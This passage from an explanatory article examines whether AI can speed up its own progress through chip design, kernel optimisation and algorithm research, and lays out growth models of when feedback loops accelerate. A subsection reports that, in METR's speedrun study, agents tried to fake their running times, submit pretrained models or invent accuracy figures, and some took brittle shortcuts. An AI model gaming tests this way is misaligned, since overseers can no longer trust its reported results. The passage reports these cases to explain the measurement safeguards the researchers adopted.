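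The project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which OpenAI believes is the fastest anyone has developed an advanced high-performance chip of this type. But the usual two to three years may cover more of the work than those nine months. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's talk at an industry conference, counts the nine months from the first RTL. The architecture concept dates from late 2024 and the tape-out from late 2025, so the design took about a year from concept to tape-out.

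Much of the project also came after tape-out. OpenAI planned to begin using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026, about two years after the concept. Even if AI had eliminated the nine months, the project would still have taken more than a year.

How much time AI saved is unknown, because there is no equivalent project without AI to compare Jalapeño's nine months with. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its software and hardware engineers, and Broadcom's skill in turning a design into silicon. Broadcom already had experience with accelerators from its work on Google's TPUs.

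For some individual circuits, OpenAI did compare AI's work with human designs:

| Part of Jalapeño | Reported gain over the human design |
|---|---|
| Multiplier for 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 56% |
| Block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers (FP4 dot product) | 21% |
| Accumulator, which keeps a 32-bit running total (FP32) | 10% |
| Matrix units | 10% less area |
| SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once | 8% less area |

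ServeTheHome describes the gains as improvements in power, performance and area, but does not say how much of the 56 per cent came from each. The larger parts of the chip improved much less than the multiplier, which makes sense because a matrix unit contains many other circuits. OpenAI says the improved arithmetic circuits let it fit more computing power into the chip.

In OpenAI's tests of three open models on the public InferenceX benchmark, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. It also completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast.

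Part of this lead depends on how OpenAI set up the comparison. Nvidia's chips can use multi-token prediction, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the GB300 used this technique on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's lead per watt fell from about 1.7 times to 1.5. OpenAI expects Jalapeño to become faster once it uses the technique too.

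OpenAI calculated work per watt from each chip's official power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying OpenAI's results by those ratings shows that one GB300 did about 20 per cent more work than one Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1, and 30 per cent more on the larger Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño's main advantage in throughput is therefore that a data centre can run more of the chips on the same electricity.

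Not all of this is due to AI. The chip's specialised architecture and its very fast HBM could each matter more than a smaller multiplier. AI also wrote some of the chip's kernels, which add to its measured performance but are not part of its design.

Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it can contribute to the feedback loop by running more copies of a model that does research, but not by training a better model.

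### Designs by very small teams

The start-up Architect Labs claims to have automated much more of the process. Two human architects wrote a specification for Redwood, a small accelerator for robots and drones. In less than two weeks, the company's AI system wrote all the RTL, the verification tests and proofs, and the software that runs the chip. The system can produce and check a new version within 48 hours of a change to the specification, unless whole-chip tests in standard EDA tools take longer.

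Redwood's final design has not yet gone to a manufacturer. For now it runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure to behave like a new design. According to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, the FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens a second with a small Qwen model, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, the product Redwood is meant to beat, produced 28. Architect Labs projects that a Redwood chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process would reach 49 tokens a second and do 3.4 times as much work per watt as the Jetson.

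The projected speed appears to depend mainly on a faster clock. The FPGA ran at 250 megahertz and the Jetson at 1,020. Redwood produced about 1.75 times as many tokens per clock cycle as the Jetson, which matches its projected speed advantage. Architect Labs therefore seems to assume that the manufactured chip would run at about the Jetson's clock speed, and that memory or other parts would not slow it down. This may be achievable, but the company still has to complete the physical layout, when designers find out how fast a clock their circuits can support. Nvidia will probably have a newer chip by then, since Research & Development World reports that it plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027.

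Architect Labs also tried a small version of the loop. It ran a Qwen model on Redwood and used the model to look for improvements to Redwood's operations. The system found several ways to improve the chip's timing and kernels. AI therefore improved the hardware it was running on, but the improved design did not produce a more capable model, so the loop stopped after one step.

At least one very small team has reached tape-out using AI. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents to build a small computer system with mathematical proofs for every layer. Work started in July 2026, and within five weeks the team had submitted a chip to a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small designs share. Expert teams took years to build earlier systems with proofs of this kind.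 The result suggests AI can greatly reduce the labour needed for a small chip, though a data-centre accelerator is a far larger project and must meet much stricter limits on speed and power.

Ricursive Intelligence has the most ambitious plan. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led the work on AlphaChip. They want to automate chip design for other companies first, and later design their own chips, train their own models on them and improve chips and models together. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes a future in which AI does everything from architecture to physical layout and designing a chip takes days instead of two or three years.

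The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* reports that by January 2026, Ricursive had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation, with fewer than ten employees. The article describes the founders' plans and their earlier work at Google, but doesn't mention any chip that Ricursive has designed or improved. The main technical evidence for the company so far is AlphaChip, which handled one step in one stage of chip design and whose advantage over older methods is disputed.

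### Shorter design or better chips?

AI could strengthen the chip technology loop by shortening the design cycle or by improving each chip, and the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose a company releases a new chip every two years, each twice as fast as the last, so speed grows by about 41 per cent a year. If AI made each new chip another 10 per cent faster, growth would rise to about 48 per cent a year. If AI instead halved the time between chips and each was still twice as fast, speed would grow by 100 per cent a year.

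The second case is optimistic because part of the improvement in each generation comes from new manufacturing processes and memory, which don't arrive sooner when designers finish early. If a company released chips twice as often, each one might improve on the last by much less.

The evidence is stronger for faster design work than for better chips. NVCell and Redwood both show AI doing months of work in days or weeks, though the figures are the companies' own. Jalapeño makes it plausible that such savings can shorten a whole project, but a single chip with no comparison can't prove it. The best evidence for better chips is a set of improved circuits, but the gains fell to only about 10 per cent in Jalapeño's matrix units. Nobody has shown that AI made a complete accelerator much better than human designers could have.

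A shorter design cycle can also lead to a better chip. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI was still making major changes to Jalapeño on the day it froze the RTL. Architects who can change a design that late can fit it to newer AI models and have time to try more alternatives. OpenAI is well into the design of a second generation. If that chip also tapes out within nine months and improves substantially on the first, it will be much better evidence than Jalapeño alone that AI has sped up chip development.

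## How much more can AI get out of existing chips?

An AI chip's rated speed is the number of calculations it could do each second if all its circuits were always busy. Many circuits are idle much of the time, and better software can recover some of the lost speed. AI models now write some of this software, and companies report speed-ups from a few per cent to more than fiftyfold. The largest speed-ups are for small parts of a system or for code that was slow to begin with. New algorithms that reduce the number of calculations a model needs offer more room for improvement, but there is less evidence that AI can find them without human help.

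### Why circuits sit idle

Circuits can only calculate once their data arrives. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, and OpenAI explains that the chip's calculating speed is the main limit at this stage. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. A typical accelerator has to reread the model's parameters from memory at each step, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write. Large models are also spread over many chips, which have to wait for each other's results.

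Poor scheduling also wastes capacity. If the jobs on a server fill its memory while half its processors are free, no new job can use those processors.

A good kernel reduces the waiting by moving less data. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, which takes a billion multiplications. If it fetched both numbers from main memory for each multiplication, it would need two billion fetches. A kernel can instead cut the matrices into tiles of 100 by 100, load two tiles into the small, fast memory beside the calculating circuits, and use each number 100 times before replacing it, which reduces the total to 20 million fetches. Larger tiles would save more, if they fit in the fast memory. The best tile size depends on the chip, the shape of the matrices and the operations before and after.

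A kernel can also combine two operations so that the result of one stays in fast memory for the other. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on Meta's AI system for writing kernels, describes how the system combined a matrix multiplication with a normalisation step. The paper reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads. Human experts might have had the same idea but would have needed a lot of trial and error to find the right tile sizes. The AI system cut the work from weeks to hours.

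### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve, the agent behind the TPU circuit in the first section, automates this kind of trial and error. Google DeepMind describes a cycle with five steps:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, together with other past attempts and their scores.
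3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator tests the new version, often starting with quick checks so that faulty programs drop out early.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the result in its database, and the cycle starts again.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a search that keeps only the best correct programs but also preserves some variety in features such as program length. Without that variety, the search could get stuck on small variations of one idea.

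Gemini can make many mistakes in this process because the evaluator filters them out. But AlphaEvolve only works on problems whose solutions a computer can score. In a Google DeepMind test on a matrix multiplication problem, AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small language model than with its usual mix of small and large ones. This suggests that a better Gemini will also make AlphaEvolve better at improving Gemini's code.

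### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

One of AlphaEvolve's first uses was to decide which server in Google's data centres should take the next job. For each server, let *c* be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this rule:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the server with the highest score. A server where the job would take 20 per cent of both the processors and the memory scores −2.4, while one where it would take 10 per cent of the processors and 50 per cent of the memory scores −5.8. The rule favours servers where the job uses both resources evenly, so that neither runs out long before the other.

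In May 2025, Google DeepMind said the rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. That is valuable at Google's size but small compared with the industry's growth. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the world's AI computing capacity grows by 0.7 per cent about every two days.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. The evaluator timed each proposed rule on real TPUs, using half of a set of matrix shapes from real use. Google DeepMind kept the other half to test whether the rule worked more generally. The work took days instead of months. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule human experts had designed, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

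AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper, standard design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have had the leaner circuit anyway.

Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool in the design of its next TPUs. According to a May 2026 update by Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data. Similar work had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

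In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, who must supply their own starting program and evaluator. The payments company Klarna says it doubled the training speed of one of its largest models (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and made major changes to the model's architecture. Klarna's gain was far larger than Google's 1 per cent gain on Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from Gemini's training code.

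### A faster part of a slow whole

A large gain in one kernel can be a small gain overall. If a kernel takes 20 per cent of a program's running time and becomes twice as fast, it now takes 10 per cent of the original time. The other 80 per cent doesn't change, so total time falls by 10 per cent. More generally, if a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast:

new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p/s

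Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Google's figures fit this pattern. A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster needs about 19 per cent less time. If this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 per cent of it. Further improvements to that kernel could therefore save at most about another 4 per cent of the original training time.

The same caution applies to the kernels that AI wrote for Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip. On selected blocks of GPT-OSS, an open model, they ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' existing versions. OpenAI points out that these figures don't apply to the full model. If the blocks took 60 per cent of the running time, for example, making them 1.8 times as fast would make the whole model about 1.36 times as fast. Jalapeño is also new, so human engineers had probably had less time to optimise kernels for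 it than for Nvidia GPUs.

### The ceiling on faster code

Even if AI improved every kernel, the hardware would limit how fast the code could run. Code that runs at 50 per cent of that limit can at most double its speed. Going from 50 to 75 per cent makes it 1.5 times as fast, but going from 75 to 90 per cent makes it only 1.2 times as fast again. The real limit is often below the chip's rated speed. For example, a kernel that already receives data as fast as the memory can deliver it can only go faster by using less data.

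Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

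A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code was very slow. If the final version does the same calculations on the same hardware, the original used at most 2 per cent of that hardware's capacity. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on the starting code and is not a real-world training speed-up. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up is still good evidence that Anthropic's models got much better at this work within a year. The human comparison is less informative, because it covers only a few hours and an expert might get much further in a week.

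New chips create room for improvement because they need new kernels. OpenAI's coding agent helped it get three open models running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months, although it hadn't originally planned to support them. AI can therefore help companies approach the limit of each new chip sooner. If the supply of new chips stopped, this source of progress would gradually run out.

### Algorithms have more room

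The ceiling applies only if the chip has to do the same calculations, and a better algorithm can require far fewer. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain since GPT-2, far more than better kernels could have achieved.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows how much faster training can get on fixed hardware. Contributors try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s, and they can change the model's design, the training method and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up across 82 records.

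Many of the early records used methods already developed elsewhere. From January 2025 on, contributors relied more on original ideas and cut the remaining time by 57 per cent, in many small steps. Some ideas developed for the speedrun have also proved useful for other models. One is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which is now widely used.

### Can AI agents continue the speedrun?

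METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the speedrun to compare the cost of progress by people and by AI agents. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined improvement of 9.8 per cent. It also used an AI model to estimate the work behind the other records. Its final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

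This cost stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That is surprising because improvements should become harder to find. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of people's time are very uncertain.

Six AI models then worked on the problem without human help, starting from the 78th record (85.56 seconds). Each could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a human would achieve the same improvement. The model is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

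OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The two most recent models in the study did better, though their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Model | Confirmed improvement | Horizon if humans need $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

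METR's main estimate is that a person could have achieved Opus 4.8's 1.5 per cent with about $3,750 of labour. The whole speedrun took an estimated $250,000 of human work. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made a minimal difference to progress in NanoGPT.

The agents mostly adjusted settings, such as the length of each training stage. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, many of them different combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer called such changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. He was more impressed by a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each training step took.

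The study may understate what AI can contribute. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, and METR thinks a better set-up would be cheaper, though it doubts the agents would find larger improvements. AI had set at least one of the earlier records, so some of the easier improvements may already have been found. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study also didn't measure what people can do with AI's help, which is how most AI research works today.

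### When agents exploit the test

An agent that tries to raise a score may exploit a flaw in the test instead of writing a better program. In early versions of its task, METR saw agents try to report their own running times, submit a model that was already trained, or make up the final accuracy. METR responded by moving the timer and the scoring into files the agents couldn't edit.

Some agents still found shortcuts. One stopped training at the first check that happened to reach the target. Another stopped updating part of the network just before reaching the target, which saved time but relied on the exact threshold. The maintainer rejected both as too brittle, although he thought the idea of freezing parts of the network late in training was reasonable. The changes he would have accepted accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's.

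Random variation can make a program look faster than it is, even when nobody cheats. Suppose an agent tests 650 equally fast programs once each, and the measured times vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent. The best result will typically look about 1.5 per cent faster than average by chance. METR therefore repeated its measurements at least 40 times for each solution with a claimed improvement, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

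Models can also reproduce other people's solutions from memory. When METR started some agents from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 applied improvements it had memorized from later records. METR didn't use those runs as evidence, because they would have made the agents look more inventive than they were.

Reported speed-ups are therefore most reliable when someone checks them outside the test that guided the search. Google's scheduling rule had such a check, since Google DeepMind confirmed the gain across Google's data centres after deployment. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up and OpenAI's faster kernels are harder to judge, because neither company describes its checks in detail.

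## When does a feedback loop keep accelerating, and when does it fade?

Each improvement in a feedback loop has two competing effects. It gives AI more capacity for research, which speeds up the next improvement, but it also uses up an idea, which usually makes the next idea harder to find.

Economists use elasticities to compare such effects. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5. If the elasticity is the same at every scale, doubling the number of researchers multiplies yearly discoveries by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

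### Research without AI

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, with *A* standing for algorithmic efficiency. The yearly improvement in *A* depends on the number of researchers, *L*, and on the level that *A* has already reached. In Ord's notation:

improvement per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

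Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as *A* rises. To keep it constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the return to research, *r*. (When effort grows at a steady rate, yearly and cumulative effort double together, so *r* can refer to either.) In the first section's imaginary laboratory, each doubling of efficiency took four times as much effort as the one before, so a doubling of effort brought half a doubling of efficiency, and *r* was 0.5.

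Whether progress speeds up depends on the total elasticity of yearly improvement with respect to *A*. This is the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when *A* is 1 per cent higher, counting every way *A* affects it.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate as *A* rises | Time for successive doublings of *A*, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (here 0.5) | Falls | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Exactly 1 | Stays constant | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
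| Above 1 (here 1.5) | Rises | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, the two competing effects balance perfectly and growth is exponential. Above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining.

In Jones's model, the only feedback route is the direct one, with an elasticity of 1 − β. Because β is positive, the elasticity is always below 1, so a fixed number of researchers can never sustain even exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

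### AI as a researcher

When AI does research, it adds a second route, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.4 per cent. The original 1 per cent rise then speeds up improvement by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it because the percentage change from each step carries into the next.

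The elasticities of separate feedback loops add together. If the direct elasticity is 0.3 and the loop through AI adds 0.8, the total is 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. Without AI, the total would be only 0.3 and progress would fade.

Because a loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, the whole loop contributes nothing if any one of them is zero. This would happen if more capable models stopped being more useful for research, however much each new algorithm raised capability. The product rule also helps because capability has no natural unit, so a researcher could use a score or its square. Squaring the score would double the elasticity of capability to efficiency and halve the elasticity of improvement to capability, but the product would stay the same.

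In the simplest case, AI does all the research, and better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. *L* is then proportional to *A*, so L^λ can be replaced with A^λ:

improvement per year ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent, which is the total elasticity, is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when *r* is greater than 1. So the software loop can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency.

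Ord points out that this equation describes growth in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

### Joining software and chips

Better chips also let a laboratory run more AI researchers. Let *S* be software efficiency and *H* chip efficiency, meaning the computing power a dollar buys. If spending on chips is fixed and AI does all the research in both fields, then:

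AI research labour = constant × S × H

Better chips and better algorithms each provide more AI researchers for both software and chips, which joins the two loops.

Suppose a fixed share of this labour works on each field, and doubling the labour doubles the speed of research (λ = 1). Cumulative research then doubles in both fields at the same time. With returns of r_S for software and r_H for chips, each doubling of cumulative research makes *S* double r_S times and *H* double r_H times. Labour is proportional to *S* times *H*, so it doubles r_S + r_H times.

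The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last. If labour has more than doubled in the meantime, the work takes less time than before. If labour has less than doubled, it takes more. Joint acceleration therefore requires:

r_S + r_H > 1

The same condition holds when λ is below 1, because each return already includes λ.

Suppose both returns are 0.6. Each doubling of cumulative research then multiplies labour by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The table shows five doublings, assuming that new algorithms and chips come into use at the end of each one. The last two columns show what would happen if chips never improved.

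| Doubling | Work needed | AI labour, both loops | Months | AI labour, software loop only | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 27.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 27.9 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 36.4 |

The fifth doubling takes 16 times as much work as the first. With both loops, there is nearly 28 times as much labour, so the doubling takes about seven months. With the software loop alone, there is only 5.3 times as much labour, so it takes three years.

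### Three cases

Other returns lead to very different outcomes:

| r_S | r_H | Sum | Time per doubling of research, both loops | Time per doubling, software loop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 13% shorter each time | 32% longer each time |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 43% shorter each time | 13% shorter each time |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 23% longer each time | 62% longer each time |

If the software and chip loops each have returns of 0.6, they can sustain acceleration only together, so stopping chip progress would make the acceleration fade. If the software loop's returns are 1.2 instead, it can sustain acceleration alone, and better chips only make the acceleration faster.

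If the two loops have returns of 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7, progress fades even with both running. Such weak loops can still matter because they amplify growth that comes from outside. If spending on chips grows by 10 per cent a year, AI research labour eventually grows by about 33 per cent a year (10 ÷ (1 − 0.7)). Progress then looks rapid and steady, but it slows once spending stops growing. Fast progress during an investment boom can therefore occur even when total returns are well below 1.

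The returns from the separate loops add up, so AI progress as a whole can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough to cause this on its own. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* reaches the same conclusion for all three loops, including chip production. Estimates of the actual returns vary widely.

### The general condition

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for any number of research fields that help one another. It uses a matrix, or table of elasticities. For software and chips with returns of 0.6 each and λ = 1, the matrix is:

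| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software research speeds up by | 0.33% | 1% |
| Chip research speeds up by | 1% | 0.33% |

Chips that are 1 per cent better provide 1 per cent more AI labour, so software research speeds up by 1 per cent. Software that is 1 per cent better also provides 1 per cent more labour, but it makes further software improvements harder to find, at a rate measured by β. With a return of 0.6, β is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The direct elasticity is then 1 − 1.67 = −0.67, which means that a 1 per cent improvement in software slows software research by about 0.67 per cent. If chips and software both improve by 1 per cent, research speeds up by about 0.33 per cent.

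If software and chips both improve by 1 per cent, research in each field speeds up by 1.33 per cent. Growth accelerates because research speeds up by more than the technology improves. The figure 1.33 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. In less symmetrical cases, one finds it by looking for the mix of gains that speeds up research in every field in proportion to that field's own gain. In general, the dominant eigenvalue must be greater than 1 for growth to accelerate.

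The dominant eigenvalues for the other two cases are 1.83 and 0.17. They differ from the sums of the returns, r_S + r_H (1.8 and 0.7), but when software and chips are joined in this way, the eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when the sum is. Software could accelerate alone if the matrix's top-left entry is above 1. That entry is 0.33 when the software return is 0.6, and 1.17 when it is 1.2.

The general condition has so far assumed fixed spending on chips, but more capable AI can raise economic output, and developers can spend part of the extra income on chips. Suppose 1 per cent more AI labour earns *y* per cent more revenue, and developers spend a constant share of it on chips. Only revenue that AI actually earns counts towards *y*. The condition for acceleration then becomes r_S + r_H + y > 1. With returns of 0.3 and 0.4, the loop would fade without the extra revenue, but a *y* of 0.4 would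 make it accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues use a more detailed version of this condition that also covers data and several uses of compute. Under this version, the economic loop could accelerate AI progress even without better algorithms. This would happen if capable AI raised output enough to pay for more training compute and data, which in turn made AI more capable.

### Research that still needs people

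The condition r_S + r_H > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, extra AI labour helps less. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises total research effort by only 0.8 per cent, because a fixed number of people do the rest. If r_S and r_H are both 0.6, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, which is below 1, so progress fades. A fairly small human contribution can therefore prevent acceleration when r_S + r_H is only just above 1.

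This calculation is still generous, because it assumes that more AI labour can always partly make up for a shortage of people. If each project needs a step that only people can do, that step limits the overall speed-up (Amdahl's law). When it takes 10 per cent of the time, even infinitely fast AI can speed up research at most tenfold. In a model by Benjamin Jones (2025; a different Jones from the 1995 model), AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

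Bottlenecks may be temporary, though. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Explosive growth also doesn't require full automation outside software. In the same paper's simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. In the simple condition, automating 5 per cent of chip research would add only about 0.05 × r_H to the sum, so a result like this requires most of the sum to come from software and the economic loop.

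Experimental compute could be a bottleneck too. If researchers can't replace experiments with more thinking, extra AI researchers will have to wait for chips. Two researchers who co-wrote the Cunningham paper list this and several other possible bottlenecks in a research note for METR. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

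### Too many researchers at once

The standard models also assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible when automation vastly increases the number of researchers. More researchers help only if a laboratory can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Even if a hundred researchers can each find a separate task, a hundred million might mostly repeat each other's work.

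In Jones's equation, this would mean λ falls as the workforce grows. The return to research, λ/β, would also fall, so a loop that started above the threshold could drop below it. Past data can't settle how soon this would happen, because no research field has had a workforce that large. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though probably later than the standard models imply.

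### Delays

The table of five doublings assumes that better chips come into use as soon as AI designs them. But Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. The fourth and fifth doublings each take under eight months. Many of the better chips from one doubling would therefore arrive too late for the next, so progress would be slower than the table shows.

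Ord found that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if a trip around the loop has a minimum length, such as three months to train a model. Without that limit, infinitely many of the doublings in the table would fit into less than eight years if they kept getting 13 per cent shorter. Growth can still be faster than exponential when trips have a minimum length, because each trip can add proportionally more than the last.

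In his analysis, growth can become infinite only if the times of all the trips around the loop add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit. He concludes that the standard models make infinite growth look easier than it is, and that we should expect acceleration without it by default. His conclusion doesn't weaken r_S + r_H > 1 as a test for acceleration, but precise dates for a "singularity", such as the six years in the simulation, depend on how a model treats delays.

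### Temporary growth spurts

Elasticities can change as technology improves, so a loop can accelerate for a while and then fade. This is the growth spurt described in the first section. Cunningham and colleagues think these spurts are likely, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

Take the earlier example of training that consists of two processes, and call their efficiencies A₁ and A₂. The compute they need adds up:

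1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂. At first the two processes use equal amounts of compute:

| Improvement in A₂ | Improvement in overall efficiency | Elasticity of overall efficiency to A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 0.50 |
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.25 |
| 9-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | 0 |

The feedback loop runs from A₂ to overall efficiency, then to AI capability and back to A₂. By the product rule, the loop weakens in proportion to the elasticity in the last column. If the other elasticities haven't changed, the loop is a fifth as strong after a ninefold improvement in A₂ as it was at the start. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve the other process.

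A natural ceiling, such as the one on kernel speed, has the same effect, because the elasticity falls as AI approaches it.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains from AI where it is easy to check whether a change works, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently. AlphaEvolve's results at Google fit this expectation. New model architectures are harder to test because someone has to train a model with each one. An early acceleration could therefore be a temporary burst in easily checked work, so a few months of faster progress wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

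### Acceleration confined to AI research

AI could also improve at an accelerating rate at AI research without improving equally at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. The software loop, in which better algorithms make AI better at finding more algorithms, requires only narrow capabilities. If each new algorithm makes AI better at kernel programming but hardly better at nursing or law, progress in algorithmic efficiency can accelerate with little effect on the economy.

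The growth of AI's broad capability depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows and how much of that growth carries over, so it can slow even when algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose efficiency grows by 20 per cent a year, and each 1 per cent gain raises broad capability by 0.5 per cent. Broad capability then grows by 10 per cent a year. If efficiency growth doubles to 40 per cent a year but each 1 per cent gain raises broad capability by only 0.1 per cent, broad capability grows by 4 per cent a year.

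Acceleration could be limited mostly to AI research if AI developers run short of the data they need to teach models other kinds of work. AI research has an advantage because many of its tasks have clear scores. Mathematics and general programming share that advantage, so they would probably accelerate too, with some economic effects. The acceleration might not stay narrow, because an AI system good only at AI research could find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with the kinds of work where data is scarce.

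A narrow acceleration would get little help from the economic loop, because AI that is no more useful to customers doesn't earn more money for chips. It might also get less help from chip technology, which depends on physical experiments. The software loop would then have to sustain the acceleration almost alone, which requires the software return, r_S, to be above 1. At 1.2, the acceleration could continue on existing chips, but at 0.6 it would fade.

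## How strong are the loops on present evidence?

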